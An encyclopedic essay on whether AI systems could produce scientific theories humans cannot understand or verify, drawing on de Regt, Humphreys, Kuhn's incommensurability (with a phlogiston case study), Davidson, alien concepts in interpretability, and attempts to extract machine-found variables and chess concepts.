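# AI-generated scientific theories that humans cannot understand or verify

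## What it would mean for a theory to be beyond human understanding

An AI system might produce a theory that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics. Physicists could use and test the theory but still be unable to explain why any of its predictions comes true.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine such an oracle and add that scientists would not be content with it, because they would also want to know how it reached its answers. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares the situation to that of chess players, who trust an engine's move because the engine wins, although even the strongest grandmasters cannot always say why it chose that move. No such physics exists yet. But AI systems already produce predictions and designs that their users cannot fully follow, and philosophers and scientists have begun to ask whether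 the same could happen with whole theories, and what would then justify relying on them. The phrase "beyond human understanding" covers several situations, and an argument about one often fails for the others.

### Framework, understanding and verification

A framework is a set of concepts, laws and accepted methods that a science uses to state and solve its problems, and it can contain many theories. Newtonian mechanics is a framework that includes the concepts of force and mass and methods for setting up equations of motion. The Newtonian account of the tides is one theory within it. An AI system could add a theory to a framework that people already know, or it could work in a framework of its own, which would be much harder for people to follow.

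Understanding a claim means being able to see why it holds, foresee its consequences without full calculation, and extend it to new cases. The part about calculation comes from the Dutch philosopher of science Henk de Regt, who first worked it out with Dennis Dieks. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) quotes de Regt's 2017 book, which calls a theory T intelligible to scientists in a given context if they "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell without solving any equation that heating it in a closed vessel raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and strike the walls harder and more often. By de Regt's second criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory,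 fits the observations and does not contradict itself. Physicists cannot use this kind of qualitative reasoning to foresee what the oracle predicts, so they have to run it to find out.

The test can show that scientists understand a theory, but a failure in 2026 does not show that they never will. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) holds that which theories count as intelligible depends on context and can change over time. In astronomy, according to *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026), colleagues two decades ago sometimes dismissed researchers who relied on computer simulations as not doing real theory, but the field now accepts simulations as a legitimate part of its knowledge. The test also states only a sufficient condition for intelligibility. As a review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding*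 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, a theory might be intelligible in some way that does not involve qualitative reasoning.

Passing it also doesn't show that the theory is true. The same review objects that a just-so story, an explanation invented after the fact to fit what everyone already knew, could be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the observations. The theory still needs verification, which means establishing that a claim is correct, with or without understanding it. Scientists verify by measurement or independent calculation. Mathematicians can also use a formal proof, which is written in a computer language so that a program can check every step.

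Understanding and verification therefore come apart in both directions, as the following table shows with one example for each combination.

| | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | A machine-found way to entangle photons, whose principle physicists worked out in 2017 | Gravitational waves, before any instrument could detect them |
| **Not understood** | Machine-found designs for gravitational-wave detectors | A future machine-made hypothesis that reads like nonsense and that nobody has tested (hypothetical) |

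Both examples in the left-hand column come from the work of Krenn's group, which uses AI programs to design physics experiments. Krenn and Champion report that a solution of the photon type usually takes weeks to understand. With two colleagues, Krenn also used an AI system to find more than a dozen detector designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than those that hundreds of researchers had developed over twenty to thirty years. After half a year of analysis, the team still could not say why these designs work. Anyone can compute what they do, by hand or with software independent of the program that found them, so "verified" here means checked by calculation, not by building a working detector.

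Gravitational waves started in the upper right cell, because they followed from general relativity long before anyone could measure them. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, use them to show how new technology can make an untestable statement testable. The example has since moved one cell to the left, which required no change in how people understood it. The lower right cell is the most awkward in practice, because a reader has no easy way to tell a real insight there from an ordinary error. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, warns that a machine's output may look implausible or hallucinatory to current science and still contain real insight. He compares it with premature discoveries such as Mendel's laws of inheritance, which were neglected because they did not fit the concepts of the time.

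### Four ways to be out of reach

A theory can land in the bottom row of the table for quite different reasons.

Discussions of AI most often concern opaque models, whose outputs people can read but whose steps from input to output no person can follow in full. The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not know, at t, every element of the process that bears on its justification. The process is *essentially* opaque to X when the nature of X makes such knowledge impossible. A review of his *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists two sources of opacity: a computation may run too fast for people to follow in detail, or no explicit algorithm may link inputs to outputs.

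A modern weather simulation is essentially opaque to people because no person can examine every step of it, yet meteorologists understand the physics in it well enough. Kaiser and colleagues treat transparency as a matter of degree, and they borrow an example from the philosopher Emily Sullivan in which the lack of it does no harm. A program can compute factorials by repeating a multiplication in a loop or by calling itself, and a scientist who only needs the factorial has no reason to care which. They also point out that a theory can be clear even when its maker is opaque. People can understand a scientist's theory without measuring the brain activity that produced it. Similarly, if an AI system wrote down a short equation relating familiar quantities, physicists could understand the equation without knowing how the system found it.

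A theory can also be fully open to view but too long to survey. Every line uses familiar terms and a person could check any one of them, but nobody can hold the whole in mind. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape in which no reader would recognise turbulence or temperature. Whether a theory is too long is a matter of degree, and the answer can change over time because better mathematics can shorten a theory. Humphreys's critics Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss held that if someone invented functions that solved a currently intractable model exactly, the model would still relate to the world in the same way. Humphreys answers that the relation would change, because the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. He also rejects the reply that people could "in principle"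 work through any simulation without a computer, which he calls a fantasy because no actual person or group could do it.

Shortening a theory does not help when the difficulty lies in its concepts, and even a half-page theory might have this problem. Philosophers speak of incommensurability when the central terms of one framework have no equivalent in another. An alien concept is one that a machine uses and that cannot be effectively translated into human concepts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes alien concepts from ideas that people were unlikely ever to think of but can understand once an AI system proposes them. Human science can state, test and absorb such ideas, whereas an alien concept would be one that people cannot themselves represent. A failure of translation does not by itself show that people cannot represent a concept, because they may extend their own framework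 or learn the foreign one from the inside, as a child learns a first language without translating it. The failure may therefore be overcome in time, although nothing guarantees that it will be.

A mind is cognitively closed to a theory or property if its make-up prevents it from ever grasping that theory or property. People could not understand a theory to which they were closed, however long they studied it or a machine explained it to them, unless their minds changed. The claim that people are closed to a theory is by far the strongest of the four, and writers sometimes shift to it from a weaker one. Krenn and Champion suggest that an advanced system could develop scientific models beyond human capabilities. Their reason is that limited memory and computing speed force people to look for simplified models. This argument is about length, and it leaves open whether the same theory has a simpler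 version that people could grasp.

The detector designs show how hard these cases are to tell apart in practice. People can see everything in a finished design and compute its behaviour, so opacity is not the obstacle. Its parts are those of optical instruments, so the vocabulary is not foreign either, at least at that level. After half a year, the team still lacked the overall idea. They may need more time or a concept that physics does not have yet. Six months of failure is too little evidence to tell which, let alone to show that no human mind could succeed.

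### Science with machines and science by machines

Humphreys saw all this as a general shift. Philosophers from Locke and Kant to Quine and Kuhn had treated knowledge as something that human beings produce and hold. He argued that computational science pushes people away from the centre, and that in a growing number of fields the best epistemic authority is no longer human. He called the resulting problem of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities the *anthropocentric predicament*. He distinguished it from the old worry that people only ever see the world from a human point of view, because earlier scientists worked with representations tailored to human minds, whereas those used in a simulation must also suit the computer.

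The seriousness of the predicament depends on who does the science. In what Humphreys calls the hybrid scenario, machines carry out at least part of the science, but people still have to read and apply the output, which creates pressure for results in a form they can use. In the automated scenario, machines do all of the science and human abilities no longer matter. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting philosophically but confined himself to the hybrid one, which he expected to last for the near term. The difference matters for the four cases above because only hybrid science has a reason to avoid or simplify theories that nobody can follow. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes where full automation could lead, with discoveries that rest on new kinds of mathematics, which AI agents could communicate to one another but could not explain to people. Attempts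 at human understanding might then only slow progress down. The paper raises this as a provocative caveat and argues for AI systems that help to formulate principles as well as predict.

### AI theory-making in 2026

Science in 2026 is still mostly a hybrid of human and AI work, though humans now do less of it in some areas. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) notes several recent projects in cognitive science that "closed the loop" of discovery with almost no involvement from researchers. Jedlička, who surveys the whole range of disciplines, finds that a scientist's role can consist largely of setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

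The results are mainly predictions, designs and proofs. The best-known predictor is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The designs in Jedlička's survey include catalysts made from five metals, which a language model coupled to a laboratory robot found and then refined with data from 100 automated experiments. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved several open problems posed by Paul Erdős and wrote its solutions as formal proofs. A general-purpose OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, in combinatorial geometry. Mathematicians who examined that solution found unexpected connections between elementary geometry and algebraic number theory, which suggests that they could follow it. The example closest to theory-making comes from theoretical physics. GPT-5.2 Pro, another OpenAI model, simplified expressions for the interactions of gluons, the particles that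 bind quarks together, and helped find a more general formula, which researchers then verified.

All of this work answered questions that people had already asked. Jedlička concludes that AI systems have made no discovery comparable to the most transformative ones in the history of science, and that they do best as tools inside research programmes that human scientists design and direct. Even in that role, they may depend on people more than reports suggest. He cites the chemist Derek Lowe, who argued that Google's Co-Scientist had relied on people to frame its drug-repurposing problem and select candidates, and that an approach to leukaemia it presented as new was already known. Ting and colleagues reach a similar view from astronomy. They use Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured problems, which come with clear goals and methods, and ill-structured ones, where the researcher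 must first work out what the problem is. Language models handle well-structured problems increasingly well, but experienced researchers report that they often fall short on ill-structured ones. These are informed judgements rather than measurements, and such judgements date quickly in this field. Jedlička's survey predates the machine-checked proofs of autumn 2026.

None of these works claims that an AI system has produced a complete new framework. Krenn and Champion come closest, citing Champion's argument that current algorithms already achieve several strong kinds of novelty while "potentially changing scientific concepts". Changing a concept is still much less than producing a new set of laws and methods. Kaiser and colleagues quote the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams, who saw no mechanism by which machines could bring about a revolution in Kuhn's sense, the replacement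 of one framework by another. Kaiser and colleagues propose necessary conditions for such a mechanism and present meeting them as a "moonshot", so in 2024 they too thought it had yet to be built.

AI may also never produce theories beyond human understanding. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* considers it plausible that systems which learn from human-generated knowledge will level off, at best, near the performance of the top human experts. If so, their theories should at least not be too difficult for those experts to understand. The Erdős results seem to count against such a ceiling, since mathematicians had left those problems open. But they come from mathematics, where a program can check every attempt, and a new framework for physics or biology would have no such checker.

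## Theories that cannot be translated into human concepts

If an AI system did produce a framework of its own, scientists would first try to restate it in terms they already knew. Historians do the same with the science of earlier centuries, and sometimes they fail. In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend called theories that resist such restatement incommensurable. They took the word from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length goes into both a whole number of times. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn likewise insisted that scientists can compare incommensurable theories and choose between them rationally.

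### Kinds that cut across each other

In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn wrote that he and Feyerabend had both come to the idea of incommensurability through problems in interpreting scientific texts. Words such as "force" and "element" often changed their meaning along with the theory around them, and both men claimed that nobody could then define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Feyerabend concentrated on these terms that have no translation in an incompatible theory. Kuhn's notion was broader. As Carrier explains in *Incommensurability and empirical comparability* (2002), it also covered the problems that scientists work on, the standards by which they judge solutions, and how they perceive what is in front of them.

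Feyerabend held that the meaning of a sentence depends on the theory behind it. In Aristotelian physics, "The ball fell down" means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while in Newton's physics it means that gravity pulled the ball down. On this view, predictions from the two theories can neither agree nor conflict as a matter of logic, even when they use the same words. Feyerabend still thought that experiments could decide between such theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Brownian motion, the random jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Observations matched Einstein's predictions about it, which supported the theory that heat is the motion of atoms. Feyerabend considered this a real test, although he thought the theory's concepts of temperature and entropy were incommensurable with those of the older thermodynamics. By the same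 reasoning, physicists could test a machine's theory against their own without being able to translate it.

According to McDonough (2003), Kuhn narrowed his claim in the last fifteen years of his career, locating the problem in terms for kinds of things, such as chemical elements or biological species. Under Kuhn's "no-overlap principle", two kinds within one theory can share members only if one kind contains the other. For example, the kind "animal" contains the kind "dog", while "dog" and "cat" share no members. Two theories are incommensurable in this later sense when a kind in one partly overlaps a kind in the other and neither contains the other.

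Kuhn's example was the word "planet". Ptolemy's planets were the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus removed the sun and the moon and added the earth, so the two sets share five members but neither contains the other. An astronomer cannot simply use both concepts side by side, because each comes with its own laws. The sun should circle the earth if it is a planet in Ptolemy's sense, but not if it is a star in Copernicus's sense. The Copernican sentence "Planets orbit the sun" makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary, where the sun is one of the planets.

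### Phlogiston and oxygen

In chemistry, a mismatch of this sort affected a whole vocabulary. Many eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought combustible bodies contained and released into the air as they burned. In this theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out once the air can hold no more phlogiston. A metal consists of phlogiston and a powdery calx, so strong heating drives off the phlogiston and leaves the calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, turns it back into metal. Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned with unusual vigour. He called it dephlogisticated air, meaning air that had lost its phlogiston and could therefore absorb much more.

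Antoine Lavoisier called the same gas oxygen and argued that a burning body combines with part of the air rather than releasing phlogiston. He held that a calx is a compound of metal and oxygen, which explains why metals gain weight when they turn into calx. This weight gain was such a problem for the phlogiston theory that one chemist, Guyton de Morveau, suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. The two theories also classify the same substances differently. Priestley considered mercury a compound and its red calx a simpler substance, while Lavoisier considered mercury an element and the calx a compound. Priestley thought common air and dephlogisticated air differed only in how much phlogiston they carried, but Lavoisier thought common air was a mixture that contained dephlogisticated air as an ingredient.

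The table shows attempted modern translations of five sentences that a chemist of Priestley's school could have written. The sentences are based on a simplified version of phlogiston theory. *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) describes how rival versions multiplied rapidly, particularly from 1784.

| Sentence in phlogiston chemistry | Attempt in modern chemistry | Result |
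|---|---|---|
| A candle in a closed jar soon goes out. | The same words | Translates |
| A mouse lives longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air. | Replace "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" | Translates, and is true |
| A metal loses phlogiston as it turns into calx. | "A metal gains oxygen as it turns into an oxide" | Describes the same event but makes a different claim about it |
| Dephlogisticated air feeds a flame well because it has room for more phlogiston. | "Oxygen feeds a flame well because ..." | The first half translates, the reason does not |
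| Phlogiston is the principle of inflammability. | No modern term for "phlogiston", or for "principle" in this sense | Does not translate |

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thought that historians could translate Priestley's sentences about phlogiston case by case, writing "oxygen" where he was talking about the gas in his jar and noting where the old term refers to nothing. Kuhn replied in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that translation has to do more than this, because a rendering can refer to the right things and still lose the meaning. For example, the name "dephlogisticated air" contains an explanation of why the gas feeds a flame, which is lost when it is replaced with "oxygen". A reader of the modernised text would find true statements next to gaps, with no idea why Priestley thought they belonged together. Kuhn called the historian's real work interpretation, which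 he considered possible and essential but distinct from translation.

Adding the word "phlogiston" to the modern vocabulary doesn't solve the problem either, because the word depends on the old sense of "principle", a constituent that gives bodies a characteristic property, and on the old division between simple and compound substances. Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, allows that speakers can add such terms to their language, but only if they keep them strictly apart from the rest and reserve them for a special purpose. A textbook can explain in modern English what phlogiston was, but it does so by teaching the reader how to use the word, since modern English has no substitute for it.

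An untranslatable term can still be connected to observation and practice. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* describes phlogiston's detailed links with observed phenomena and practical operations, and adds that Lavoisier relied just as heavily on caloric, a fluid of heat that nobody could observe either. Engineers might similarly learn to produce or remove whatever an untranslatable term in a machine's theory refers to, long before anyone could explain what it was.

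### Translating a theory and learning it

Kuhn accepted that, with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another. He thought modern readers could understand old science in the same way, by learning its language. A historian who does this becomes bilingual but may still be unable to translate between the two languages. Philosophers often assume that people can translate whatever they can learn, and Kuhn objected that this needs an argument. He had learned to read Aristotle's physics this way himself. It seemed full of nonsense until he realised that the word usually translated as "motion" covered every change with a beginning and an end, including growth.

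He described the same process in physics students learning Newton's terms. They first need words for bodies, places and times, and enough mathematics to describe a path. Teachers then introduce "force" mostly through examples, such as muscular effort or a stretched spring, and make almost no use of definitions. The examples have to be varied, and they often include cases where the word does not apply. Kuhn remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass to suggest what motion without force would look like. Students also have to give up an old intuition, because children take a thrown stone as the model of forced motion and a falling stone as free, whereas a Newtonian regards both as forced. They cannot learn the terms one at a time, because they learn what "mass" means partly by learning Newton's second law, which equates force with mass times acceleration.

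Some of these conditions would favour people who tried to learn a machine's theory as a second language. A system that predicts the results of human experiments shares a vocabulary for instruments and readings with its users. It can also supply unlimited examples, whereas a historian studying Aristotle cannot get new ones from him. If an AI system sorted crystals into two groups by a concept that nobody recognised, a student could submit thousands of crystals and see which group the system put each one in.

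In other respects the learner would be worse off than Kuhn's students, who get their examples from someone who already belongs to the community of speakers. A machine's theory would at first have no human speakers, so no teacher would know from experience which examples help, and no bilingual colleague could point out a subtle mistake. Also, every theory that historians have relearned had once passed from teachers to students, so people with ordinary memories must have been able to learn it. A theory passed only between machines has never had to be learnable by people. Kuhn was confident that people can learn what they cannot translate, but he was writing about human languages, and the claim may not hold for a machine's theory.

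AI systems trained on human texts already handle human language fluently, while people might never master the machine's. If Kuhn is right, knowing both languages would not guarantee that the system could translate its theories, because its language might express things that human language cannot. A historian can likewise know exactly what "phlogiston" meant and have no modern word for it. If translation failed, the system could only teach people its language, and those who did not finish learning it would find it hard to tell whether a simplified version of a theory was faithful.

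### Davidson's case against untranslatable frameworks

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that the idea of an untranslatable framework made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he remarks that defenders of the idea explain the supposedly foreign concepts in their own language, as Kuhn does when he describes pre-revolutionary science in modern terms. A short argument against the idea is that any evidence that people cannot interpret an activity is equally evidence that the activity is not speech. Davidson believed this but thought it needed support.

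1. A conceptual scheme goes with a language. Speakers of two languages share a scheme if someone can translate one language into the other, so a truly different scheme requires a language that resists translation into any that people know.
2. To recognise such a case, people need a test for whether something is a language that does not depend on translating it. The usual proposals are that a language organises the world or experience, or that it fits them.
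3. Organising fails as a test. A person organises a closet by arranging the things in it, and a language could organise nature only if nature already consisted of separate things. An observer would have to pick these out with familiar concepts, and a language that organised them would be very like the observer's own.
4. To fit all possible evidence is simply to be true. A different scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
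5. People do not understand what it is for the sentences of a language to be true independently of translation. Davidson relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence *s*, a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *p* translates *s* into the language of the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.
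6. So nobody can make sense of a language that is largely true and completely untranslatable.

A chain of interpreters would not help. Davidson imagines that people can translate Saturnian, and that the Saturnians claim to translate Plutonian, which people cannot. He asks how anyone would know that the Saturnians were translating at all, since people might have misunderstood the claim itself. An AI system that describes its own theory in fluent English is in the Saturnians' position. Its users understand the English but cannot tell from that whether it translates anything else.

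Davidson treats partial failure of translation separately. An interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts has to work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together, and can start only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. If a companion with good eyesight looks at a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, it is usually sensible to conclude that he uses the word differently, though one could also conclude that he is mistaken about the boat. Davidson holds that evidence can never settle whether a speaker has different concepts or different beliefs, and concludes that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts.

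The argument depends mostly on step 5, which is open to doubt. Archaeologists believe that many clay tablets in Linear A, the undeciphered script of Minoan Crete, are accurate records of goods, although nobody can translate them. Davidson could answer that archaeologists can already read the numerals and some of the signs for commodities, and that they regard the rest as translatable in principle. This is a fair answer for Linear A, whose writers were human, but it is weaker for a machine's theory, because whether the rest is translatable in principle is the point in dispute.

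Even if the argument works, a theory that people can otherwise read could still contain alien concepts. Davidson accepts that a breakdown in translation is intelligible when it is local and the surrounding text translates well. Kuhn's later thesis requires only this kind of local breakdown. "Phlogiston" and "principle" fail to translate, but they appear in long passages about jars, candles and mice that otherwise translate easily. A machine's theory would probably be similar, because its predictions have to be in terms that its users can check. Davidson might insist that users could describe the untranslated part equally well as a disagreement or as a difference in concepts. Under either description, a scientist who wanted to use the theory still could not state what it claims.

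People can also detect a theory by testing its predictions. Suppose the parts of an AI system exchange long strings of unknown symbols, and the system then forecasts in ordinary units when a metal beam will crack. If the forecasts come true, but fail when engineers scramble the strings, the engineers have good evidence that the strings carry information about the beam, even though nobody has translated any of them.

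*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three criteria, from work by Jacqueline Harding, for when activity inside a neural network represents a property. The activity must correlate with the property, the network must use that information in its task, and researchers must be able to alter the activity so that the network treats an input that lacks the property as if it had it. Researchers have to name the property in advance to apply the first and third criteria, which they could not do for an alien concept. They could approximate the second by removing a pattern of activity that they cannot interpret and measuring how far performance falls.

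Such tests don't give Davidson what he asked for. A tide predictor built from pulleys forecasts high water correctly, and bending a pulley ruins the forecast, yet nobody would treat the pulleys as sentences about the moon. Correct prediction shows that something in a system tracks the world, but not that the system makes claims that are true or false. If we already grant that a system has a theory, though, these tests can help locate the part that nobody can read.

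Davidson also sets aside, in a parenthesis, cases where translation works in only one direction. With AI, such cases may be normal. If a system could express everything in English within its own framework, but English could not express everything in that framework, the system could compare the two even though no human could. Davidson's conclusion concerns what people could ever judge. Claiming that no difference exists takes a further step, which he would take because he thought a difference nobody could recognise was unintelligible. Whether some truths lie permanently beyond human minds is a separate question.

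### Alien concepts and the case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define alien concepts using sets. They write about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do from their internal workings, but the definition applies equally to a machine's scientific theories. C_M is the set of concepts the machine understands, and C_H is the set the human interpreter understands.

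- C_M ∩ C_H contains the concepts that both have, which they can use to communicate.
- C_M ∖ C_H contains what remains of the machine's concepts after removing the shared ones.
- C_A, the set of alien concepts, is the part of that remainder that resists effective translation into human terms.

If the machine's concepts (C_M) all lie within the interpreter's (C_H), the interpreter can understand every one of them. If some do not, which concepts are left over matters more than how many there are. A Ptolemaic astronomer who met a machine with Copernicus's concepts would have lacked the Copernican concept of "planet", so that concept would have been in C_M ∖ C_H. After some study, the astronomer would have learned it, and it would have moved into C_H.

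Kuhn's distinction shows that the definition is ambiguous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts as both untranslatable and fundamentally incomprehensible to people, treating the two as equivalent. But the set of untranslatable concepts, C_A, may be large even if there are few or no concepts that people can never learn. The sets also treat concepts as separate items that people could learn one at a time. If Kuhn is right about "force" and "mass", people have to learn such concepts in groups, and someone who studied one machine concept on its own might not understand it.

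Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts matter to what a machine does, and they call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, provided that the intelligence falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, people can understand most of it. They may need a great deal of time, good explanations and memory aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi model the conjecture on computation, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and storage. They offer no arguments for the conjecture and leave the complexity class for others to define. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form holds, but this is not evidence that it holds.

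The computer analogy supports less than it seems to. A clerk with a pencil could in principle carry out the steps of any program without seeing why it works, and understanding includes foreseeing consequences without the full calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also ask for a relatively short explanation, and suggest that its length might grow more slowly than the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. That condition alone still allows explanations too long for anyone to read. For a network with a trillion parameters, an explanation whose length was the square root of that number would have a million symbols, about as many as a long novel. But a length of a trillion to the power 0.9 would also meet the condition, and that explanation would have some 63 billion symbols.

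AI researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a more definite reason to expect human and machine concepts to overlap. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume summarize nearly everything about them that matters outside the box. The hypothesis is that much of the world can be summarized this way, and that any system that has to predict it efficiently will tend to arrive at the same summaries, whatever the system is made of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list it among several arguments that sufficiently large neural systems come to share a core of concepts, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. Other researchers report that large networks become more alike as they improve, although that alone would not make them similar to people.

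Phlogiston is an awkward case for the hypothesis, because Priestley and Lavoisier had the same kind of brain and worked on the same gas, yet divided up its chemistry in ways that do not match. A defender can reply that the hypothesis concerns systems that predict well, and that chemists did eventually agree on oxygen. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis less reassuring in the meantime. The concepts of a machine well ahead of human science might match those of chemists in a later century but not those of chemists today, just as Lavoisier's did not match those of the phlogiston school. Human and machine concepts may also overlap less where machines work with data or tasks that people have never dealt with.

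Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the concepts of current networks differ from human ones, and they do not know how much scale it would take to close the gap. They therefore distinguish natural abstraction, the claim that people and machines learn the same concepts, from the claim that people could learn a machine's concepts from the right explanation. The first claim entails the second, but explanatory optimism needs only the second, so it could be true even if natural abstraction is false. The second claim is also easier to study directly, because researchers can take a concept that a machine has and humans lack and try to teach it to someone.

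## Attempts to extract and teach machine concepts

Several groups have tried to find unfamiliar concepts in AI systems, and one then taught what it found to chess grandmasters. The earliest attempts used simpler material, such as videos of a swinging pendulum. Physicists already know which quantities describe a pendulum, so they can compare those with the ones a machine finds.

### Variables found in videos

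Physical laws relate state variables, the quantities that together fully describe the condition of a system at a given moment. For a pendulum, these are usually the angle of the arm and how fast it is changing. People had to form such concepts before they could state any laws. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the laws of thermodynamics came only after concepts such as temperature and entropy. People had supplied the variables for most earlier programs that searched for physical laws. The Columbia University team wanted a program to find the variables itself from raw video.

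A colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, while a pendulum needs two. One frame does not even contain both of them, because a still picture does not show speed. The method therefore works with pairs of frames:

1. The team trained a neural network to compress two consecutive frames into a shorter list of numbers and to predict the next two frames from that list. The lists still had at least 64 entries.
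2. They estimated how many independent quantities the lists contained by treating each list as a point in space. If such points lie along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within reach, and if they lie on a surface, it quadruples the number. In general, the number of neighbours within a small distance *r* grows as *r* to the power *d*, and *d* is the number of variables.
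3. They trained a second network to squeeze each list into exactly *d* numbers and then reconstruct it. They called these numbers neural state variables.

The method found two variables for a single pendulum, four for a rigid double pendulum (one arm hanging from the end of another), and six for an elastic double pendulum. Physicists would give the same numbers. But the team had rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so the method relied to some extent on prior human knowledge of mechanics. The rounding would also fail for systems with an odd number of variables. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), a later work on the same problem, gives three variables for the wake behind a cylinder in a flowing fluid.

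The team also filmed a lava lamp and a flame, for which nobody knows the correct number. For these, they could say only that the estimates ranked the systems in a sensible order.

To find out what the variables meant, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate familiar quantities from them, using measured values for 30 per cent of the data. For the rigid double pendulum, the errors were about 10 degrees for the angle of each arm, 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two speeds, and 0.06 joules for the energy. With a standard statistical summary of the first network's lists in place of the variables, the errors were at best 17 degrees for the angles and 164 and 322 degrees per second for the speeds. The four variables together therefore contain a good deal of information about the angles, speeds and energy, but no single variable has to be a familiar quantity such as the angle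 of the upper arm. A network could instead use the sum and difference of two familiar quantities, which would contain the same information but look strange to a physicist.

This kind of comparison can only find quantities that somebody thought to measure. If one of the flame's variables corresponded to nothing in current physics, the researchers would have had no values to train on. They left translating such variables into human physics to future work. The 2024 paper took a step towards this by constraining the variables to change smoothly over time, because variables found without that constraint were badly disorganised and hard to analyse.

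### Translating a network into a formula

Once the variables are known, a program can use symbolic regression to search for an equation that connects them. It tries formulas built from variables, constants and operations such as multiplication or sine, and looks for one that is accurate and short, typically by minimising the error plus a penalty for length. Jedlička traces such efforts to BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s that searched for simple numerical laws relating two variables.

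Researchers can use the same technique to translate an opaque model, by fitting a formula to the model's outputs instead of to measurements. Suppose a network predicts how long a pendulum takes to swing back and forth. The search might return *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is the pendulum's length and *g* the strength of gravity. From this formula, a physicist could see that making the pendulum four times as long doubles the time, and could work out how it would swing on the moon. The network alone doesn't provide either insight, even if it predicts just as accurately.

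The translation is only as readable as the variables allow. With the angle θ and the angular velocity ω, a frictionless pendulum obeys two short equations:

dθ/d*t* = ω and dω/d*t* = −(*g*/*L*) sin θ.

If a network used *u* = θ + ω and *v* = θ − ω instead, with suitable units, the equations for the same motion would be:

d*u*/d*t* = (*u* − *v*)/2 − (*g*/*L*) sin((*u* + *v*)/2)

d*v*/d*t* = (*u* − *v*)/2 + (*g*/*L*) sin((*u* + *v*)/2).

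These formulas are still manageable, but each mixes motion with gravity, and a program that favors shorter ones is less likely to find them. With a more tangled combination of θ and ω, there might be no short formula, even though the physics would be the same. Programs that found impressive laws mostly avoided this problem. Chen and colleagues mention one that recovered equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and an earlier one of their own that analyzed pendulums. Both were given suitable variables in advance.

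A formula can also reproduce a network's answers without describing how the network arrives at them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Fitting a formula to inputs and outputs can establish only behavioural faithfulness. That may be enough for a physicist who wants a law of nature, since the formula can be tested against nature directly, but not for someone who wants to know what concepts the network uses. The formula also may not be a sensible law, as Keyon Vafa and colleagues found with a network that predicted orbits well.

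### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Much expert knowledge, including in chess, has never been written as a formula. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network. This fits the idea that different minds working on the same task arrive at similar concepts.

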